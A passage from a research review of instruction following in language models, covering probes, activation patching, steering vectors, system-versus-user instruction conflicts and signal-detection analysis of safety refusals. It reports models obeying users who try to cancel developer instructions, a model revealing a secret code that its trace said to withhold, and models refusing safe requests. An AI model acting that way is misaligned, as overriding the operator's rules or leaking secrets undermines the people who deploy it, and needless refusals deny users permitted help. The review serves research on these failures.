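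Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of constraint into three groups based on these results. "Planning" constraints apply to the reply as a whole, such as its length or its number of placeholders. "Precision" constraints depend on exact details, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. The rest are "Neutral". With reasoning on, compliance rose by 5.3 points for Planning and fell by 8.5 points for Precision.

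The split in Qwen3 arises partly because Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how they had changed. Applying the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent was a fairer test. In all four, Planning improved by 11 to 20 points and Precision worsened by 5 to 10.

Longer replies explain some of the loss, since each extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. Among pairs of replies of similar length, the Precision loss in Qwen3 shrank to about 2 points. That comparison leaves out the prompts where reasoning changed the length most, so it may understate the effect.

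The pattern fits Rocchetti and Ferrara's account of separate abilities, but it does not show that compliance signals are separate too. A model could need different skills to count placeholders and avoid commas, yet still have a single signal for whether a reply breaks the rule.

Senthil Kumar also used activation patching to test whether the activations on the prompt determine these failures. When the model met a constraint in one mode but not the other, each patch copied the output of one attention or MLP block, across the whole prompt, from the successful run into the failed one, and the model then wrote a new reply. For 52% of the 156 Precision failures and 31% of the 59 Planning failures, at least one patch led the model to meet the constraint. Senthil Kumar suggests that success on Planning constraints depends more on the reasoning itself, which a patch to the prompt can't supply.

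These rescue rates are generous, because a failure counted as rescued if any one of at least 56 patches worked. When any patch worked, more than three quarters of them did, regardless of layer. Specific information about a constraint is unlikely to be present in nearly every block, so the failures may have been borderline cases that almost any disturbance could reverse.

A more basic problem arises if the prompts for the two modes differ only in their final tokens. The activations before those tokens are then identical in both runs, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Copying them would change nothing, so any rescued failures would come from small numerical differences that grow as the model generates text. A control patch from another run in the same failing mode should rescue no failures. If it does rescue some, a patch from the other mode needs to exceed that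 rate.

### Attention to constraints

Intuitively, models might break instructions because they stop attending to them. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured attention to constraints, but the failures it studied were wrong answers rather than broken constraints.

Qi and colleagues first collected problems that a model had solved, then added five constraints that its correct solution already met, such as limits on length or method. Llama 3.1 8B then solved only 87% of the maths problems it had solved before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 97%, although the constraints should have made no difference. When the researchers made the problems longer without adding constraints, Llama solved 93%, so over half of its loss can come from changing the prompt alone. The same was roughly true of four of the other five models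 in that comparison.

For each attention head, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half of its attention, then computed

score = (share of those tokens that belong to the constraints) / (share of all tokens in the context that belong to the constraints)

Qi and colleagues averaged this score over the heads in the last four layers. Across seven models, wrong answers to maths problems had higher scores than right ones, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer. They suggest that too much attention to constraints interferes with reasoning.

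The causation could also be reversed, if a model that is failing to solve a problem attends more to the formatting requirements it can still meet. The score may also depend on length, because the constraints make up a smaller share of the context as the answer grows. If their share of the most-attended tokens stays the same, the score doubles when the context doubles. If the wrong answers were longer, this alone would raise their scores. Reducing attention to the constraints while the model answers, and checking whether accuracy improves, would test the proposed cause directly.

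High attention to a constraint is a poor candidate for a general compliance signal, because a model can attend closely to a constraint and satisfy it while getting the task wrong. When Qi and colleagues required models to include certain keywords, the models satisfied over 94% of these requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

### Uncertainty about compliance

Confidence is relevant to instruction following when a model has to estimate the probability that its reply followed the instruction. A calibrated estimate would let an assistant warn the user that a summary may exceed the word limit, or rewrite the summary before sending it.

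In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested uncertainty estimation under controlled conditions, because ordinary benchmarks mix several influences on a model's uncertainty. They found that existing methods perform poorly, especially when a reply breaks an instruction in a subtle way. Methods that use the model's internal states did somewhat better but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

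The usual measures of confidence suit factual answers better than compliance. One forbidden word in a 300-word reply may hardly change the reply's log-probability, and may even be the most likely choice in its sentence. Agreement between samples misses consistent violations, just as it misses consistent wrong answers. Asking the model to check its own reply avoids these problems, but the model must be able to do the check, and a model that can't count words reliably can't tell whether a reply has 50 words or 51.

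Rocchetti and Ferrara's results fit this difficulty with subtle errors. Their probes averaged 82 to 84% on character counts, which were at least 20 characters apart, so every swapped response missed the target by a wide margin. The probes averaged 72 to 76% on word counts, which could differ by a single word.

Agarwal's recipe experiment shows that a model can follow a restriction without being able to describe it. Before training, 4% of the model's ingredient lists left out all five banned ingredients. After training on examples, 90% did. But when Agarwal asked each model which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the trained model named 0.16 of the five on average, compared with 0.48 for the untrained one. Training with a reward for leaving out the ingredients reduced this to 0.07, probably because the reward penalised the words themselves, so the model learned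 not to mention them in any context.

In another test, Agarwal asked a model which ingredients it would use and compared the list with the recipe it wrote. In 87.8% of cases, the list correctly predicted whether a banned ingredient would appear, which was better than the best probe. But listing ingredients is part of writing a recipe, so this may only show that the model makes the same choices twice. A question such as "How likely is it that your recipe will contain sugar?" would be a better test of self-knowledge.

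Any test of this kind of confidence needs the same baseline as the probes. A model that always states 80% confidence for keyword instructions and 20% for banned words could be well calibrated and have a high AUROC without detecting any violations. Its confidence must also be higher for compliant replies than for violations of the same instruction.

These studies also don't show whether models use one internal signal for both correctness and compliance or a separate signal for each. Kumaran and colleagues studied stated confidence by swapping activations between runs, and the same method could help answer this. A researcher would collect replies that are correct but break a constraint, and replies that satisfy it but are wrong. After each reply, the model would rate its confidence that the answer is right and, in a separate run, its confidence that it followed the instruction. The researcher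 would then copy the activation at the end of one kind of reply into a run with the other kind. If the model has separate signals, the two ratings should move in opposite directions. If it has only one, they should move in the same direction.

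## How a model resolves conflicting instructions

Most experiments so far used instructions that a model could follow at the same time. In many applications, though, a model may receive conflicting instructions from two sources. The developer writes a system message, which the user usually doesn't see, and the user writes the messages after it. AI companies generally intend the system message to take priority, a rule that researchers call the instruction hierarchy.

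Conflicts between instructions help to show whether a model ignored an instruction because it gave another one priority or because it couldn't follow it. A model that breaks a word limit may be unable to count words. But suppose a model writes valid JSON when only the system message asks for it, and plain English when only the user asks for that. If it writes plain English when given both requests, inability can't explain why it ignored the system message.

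### Measuring priority

In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues built a benchmark of 41 conflicts, each between two constraints that exclude each other, such as replying in English and replying in Spanish. A program checks whether a response meets each constraint. The team tested eight models in four conditions.

| Condition | System message | User message |
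|---|---|---|
| A | One constraint | Task |
| B | No constraint | One constraint and the task |
| C | One constraint | The opposing constraint and the task |
| D | No constraint | Both constraints and the task |

Every conflict was tested in both directions, so each constraint sometimes came from the system and sometimes from the user. In conditions A and B, every model followed the constraint at least 94% of the time. In condition C, the share of replies that followed only the system's constraint ranged from 10% to 96%.

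A low share in condition C could mean only that a model favours whichever instruction comes last. Condition D controls for this by putting both constraints in the user's message. The effect of using the system message is then

system authority delta = share following the system's constraint in C − share following the first constraint in D

with the constraints worded plainly in both conditions.

| Model | System authority delta |
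|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

The result for Gemma 3 27B helps check the measure. The model's chat format has no separate system role and puts the system text into the user's message, so conditions C and D are nearly the same prompt and the delta should be close to zero.

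The negative values are more surprising, because they mean moving an instruction into the system message made these models less likely to follow it. Layout may partly explain this. In condition D the two constraints are side by side, while in condition C the chat format separates them and only the user's constraint is next to the task.

The wording of the user's message also mattered much more in some models than in others. When the user tried to cancel the developer's instructions, both Llama models followed the system message at most 2% of the time, while Gemma 4 31B still mostly followed it.

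A model can detect a conflict between instructions and still resolve it incorrectly. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the contradiction in 34% of its replies and Gemma 4 31B in only 4%, but Gemma 4 31B gave the system message far more weight.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) shows that a model can break the system's instruction for reasons other than giving priority to the wrong instruction. The study used the reasoning traces of three models to find where each failure began. Sometimes the trace omitted or misstated the system's instruction. Sometimes it mentioned both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one. Sometimes it resolved the conflict correctly, but the reply still broke the system's instruction.

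When Kariyappa and Suh placed the conflicting messages next to each other, most of Qwen3.6 35B's failures on formatting and wording rules came from favouring the wrong instruction. As they inserted up to eight unrelated exchanges between the messages, more of its failures came from missing the system's instruction. In safety-related conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed after reaching the right decision in its trace. In one example, it wrote in its trace that the reply must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code in the reply.

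A language model classified these failures, and a trace may not reflect the computation that produced the reply. Still, the failures are a good reason not to assume that every violation means the model chose the user's instruction over the system's. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' conflicts, no unrelated exchanges separate the two instructions, so the model probably misses instructions less often.

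### Predicting which side will win

Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction over the user's in only 10% of conflicts. To test whether the model's activations predict which instruction it would follow, Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its reply. They kept equal numbers of cases where the model followed the system and where it followed the user, then trained linear probes to tell the two apart. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

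The right baseline is the score a probe could get by recognising only the kind of conflict, not the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because the system instruction wins some kinds of conflict much more often than others. Compliance probes could use the type of instruction as a shortcut in the same way.

The team therefore trained a classifier on a description of each prompt: which conflict it contained, which constraint came from the system message, and how each message was phrased. The classifier scored 0.80 without using any activations, so only the remaining 17 points could reflect something in the activations beyond these features.

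Even 0.80 may be too low a baseline. The classifier was a logistic regression that gave each feature its own weight, so it could not represent swapping the constraints as having opposite effects in different conflicts. A model that always replies in English follows a system instruction to use English but not one to use Spanish. In another conflict, swapping the constraints may have the reverse effect, depending on which constraint the researchers listed first. A table with a separate success rate for each conflict in each direction would capture both effects and might score well above 0.80.

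The team also trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b. The best ones scored 0.95 and 0.93, against baselines of 0.75 and 0.77. These scores are weaker evidence that the outcome can be predicted before the model replies, because the Qwen probe read the last token of the finished reply, after the model had already followed one of the conflicting instructions, and the gpt-oss probe read the first token of the reply.

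Probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 0.50 on other categories in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss, so they found no general signal for "the system wins", much as earlier probes found no general compliance signal. Even when tested on the category they were trained on, they averaged only 0.68 in Qwen and 0.65 in gpt-oss. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop from the main probes' accuracy, but the drop also suggests that the main probes gained much of their accuracy by telling categories apart.

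### Directions that separate but do not steer

The team used three methods to find a direction that separates the two outcomes. The first is the difference between two mean activations (μ), as in many steering vectors. The mass-mean method corrects this for how much the activations vary within each group, using their covariance matrix Σ:

θ = Σ⁻¹ · (μ(system wins) − μ(user wins))

The third method, logistic regression, reached a best balanced accuracy of 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.81 for the difference in means and 0.97 for the mass-mean direction.

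Yet the directions were very different. The difference-in-means direction had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.02 with the mass-mean direction and 0.07 with the logistic regression direction. Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. The mass-mean and logistic regression directions were more similar, at 0.30.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, which vary independently and follow normal distributions:

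| | Difference between the group means | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 10 | 20 |
| Second number | 1 | 0.25 |

The difference in means is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first number. The mass-mean method divides each difference by the variance and gives (0.025, 16), which points almost entirely along the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.10. The difference in means classifies about 60% of cases correctly and the mass-mean direction about 98%, because the groups overlap much less on the second number. These results don't show which number the later layers use. If those layers respond only to the first number, adding the mass-mean direction will hardly change the output.

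To test whether the directions affect the model's behavior, the team steered Llama 3.1 8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a logistic regression probe on each conflict, averaged the four probe directions, rescaled the average to length 1, and added it at layer 12.

| Direction added | Share of usable replies that followed the system |
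|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| One conflict's direction, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Mass-mean direction | 0.156 |

The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it barely changed which side won, and it caused refusals and repetition. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a steering vector. Averaging the four directions may have helped by keeping what they share and shrinking what is specific to each conflict. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in a similar direction to the average but steered less well.

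In the conflicts over lists and greetings, steering with the averaged direction made the model follow the system prompt most of the time, whichever constraint the prompt contained. This is good evidence that the direction affects which instruction takes priority, because a direction that simply favoured "Hello" would have failed when the system prompt required "Greetings".

For the JSON and tense conflicts, steering worked in only one direction. With steering, the model switched to plain text when the system instruction required it, but almost never switched to JSON. The paper's opening illustration nevertheless shows steering producing valid JSON. The vector may favour one kind of output in these two conflicts.

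### Why broken text had to be excluded

With one setting of the probe trained on all four conflicts together, the verifiers scored system compliance at 0.276, about twice the unsteered rate, although 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore calculated

genuine system compliance = usable replies that follow the system / all usable replies

Filtering out damaged replies prevents nonsense from counting as success, but it also leaves those replies out of the denominator. The filter seems to have removed more replies from the cases where steering worked. Six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction scored above 0.65 at the best strength, including four at 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67. A simple average over all eight would be at least 0.59, so the pooled figure can be as low as 0.530 only if the successful combinations had fewer usable replies.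 Dividing the number of usable, compliant replies by the total number of replies would give a stricter measure.

A verifier can also misclassify readable replies. When the system instruction was to use the present tense and the user instruction was to use the past, one steered reply about saving money used the future tense, telling the user that they would never manage it. The verifier counted the reply as present tense because it found few past-tense verbs.

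The steering evidence comes from one model and four conflicts, and the team built the averaged direction from those same conflicts. Testing the direction on the other 37 conflicts would show whether it generalises. It would also be useful to steer in condition D, where both constraints come from the user. If the model then favoured the first constraint, the direction would concern the order of the instructions and not the authority of the system message. All 41 conflicts concern the form or wording of the reply, so the results may not carry over to safety rules.

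### System messages and social cues

A user can also give one constraint more authority in ordinary language, for example by attributing it to a CEO and a conflicting constraint to an intern. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used 120,000 prompts to compare such conflicts with system–user conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B. The social cues were job rank, expertise and majority opinion.

Linear probes predicted which constraint the model would follow, with AUROCs above 0.89. The directions for the three social cues were similar to one another, but the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to them. Zeng interprets this as evidence that the model represents the two kinds of conflict separately. The difference could also come from the prompts' layout, since the social-cue prompts put both constraints in the user's message, while the system–user prompts put them in different messages.

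Zeng then measured how much each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the logit of the first token the model predicted. With C for an instruction's total contribution, its share is

share of instruction A = C(A) / (C(A) + C(B))

| Measure | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| System or majority has at least as large a share | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| The two shares have opposite signs | 25.6% | 16.4% |
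| Of those, system or majority has the positive share | 10.9% | 71.7% |

Zeng describes the last row as a percentage of all prompts, but 71.7% can't be part of 16.4%, so it must be a percentage of the prompts with opposite signs. The majority's instruction therefore influenced the first token much more often than the system's did.

Zeng also treats opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected a conflict. That inference is too strong, because an instruction to write in French could lower the logit of an English word even if the model never compares the two instructions.

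Zeng made a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on system–user conflicts from the mean on majority–minority conflicts. Steering with it did not make the model favour the system prompt. On a question with conflicting word limits, it shortened the reply whether the shorter limit came from the system prompt or the user. In another test, the system prompt limited the model to fewer than two uses of the word "like", and the steered model wrote it 339 times in a repetition loop. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. But damage to the model's text explains many of these examples at least as well, especially since random vectors sometimes had similar effects.

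In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later changed the influence of the instructions directly. They looked for attention heads where the user's constraint contributed more to the predicted first token than the system's did. In those heads, they multiplied the vectors carried from the system's constraint by 3.5 and those from the user's by 0.25. If a head gives a weight of 0.2 to the system's constraint and 0.6 to the user's, the edit is equivalent to changing those weights to 0.7 and 0.15.

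Editing selected attention heads raised compliance with the system's constraint from 4–18% to 70–92% in two Llama models and a Qwen model with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models can therefore follow that constraint under conflict when its influence is strong enough. But the method takes as input where each constraint is and which one has priority, so its success doesn't show that the models themselves represent authority. Editing every head worked about as well as editing the selected ones, although it caused more repetition.

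### Willingness and discrimination

A change that makes a model follow the system more often may not improve its judgement about when it should. Signal detection theory separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals in 13 models. They measured how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones with d′, as in the study of error detection. Here d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. They also calculated the criterion,

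c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

which measures response bias. A lower value means that the model is more willing to refuse anything.

The experiment varied the system message while keeping the requests fixed. The criterion, c, averaged 0.30 when the message emphasised refusing and 0.55 when it emphasised answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on sensitivity, d′, were smaller and less consistent. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, but the change in d′, from 2.36 to 2.41, was not statistically significant.

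If d′ stays at 2.4, the formulas give these refusal rates for the two averages of c:

| System message | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasises answering (c = 0.55) | 74% | 4% |
| Emphasises refusing (c = 0.30) | 82% | 7% |

A safety test containing only unsafe requests would show an improvement from 74% to 82%, even though the model had become no better at recognising such requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure also has a weakness, because it counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse. A small language model classified the replies and agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a sample of 105.

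*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14.

The steering experiments on system–user conflicts included only cases where the model should follow the system message. A vector that made the model ignore every user request about format would therefore score well, even if it didn't help the model tell which instruction takes priority. Adding prompts where the system message sets a default format but lets the user change it would reveal the difference. A model that can tell which instruction takes priority should follow the user on those prompts and the system message on the others.

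In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a different decision, whether a model should use a tool. Their results show why accuracy alone is not enough. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 Mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

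Researchers trained a probe on each model's own yes-or-no answers about whether an action was worthwhile, then steered the model along the probe's direction. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, steering raised the tool-call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered the decision criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3 points. This result alone can't show that steering leaves discrimination (d′) unchanged, because the team considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

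Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them on other benchmarks. The models acted more readily on every benchmark, but AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five where the team could measure it. Copies trained to imitate a model steered in a random direction shifted less. Accuracy improved where a model had not acted readily enough before, and usually fell or stayed about the same where it had already acted too readily.
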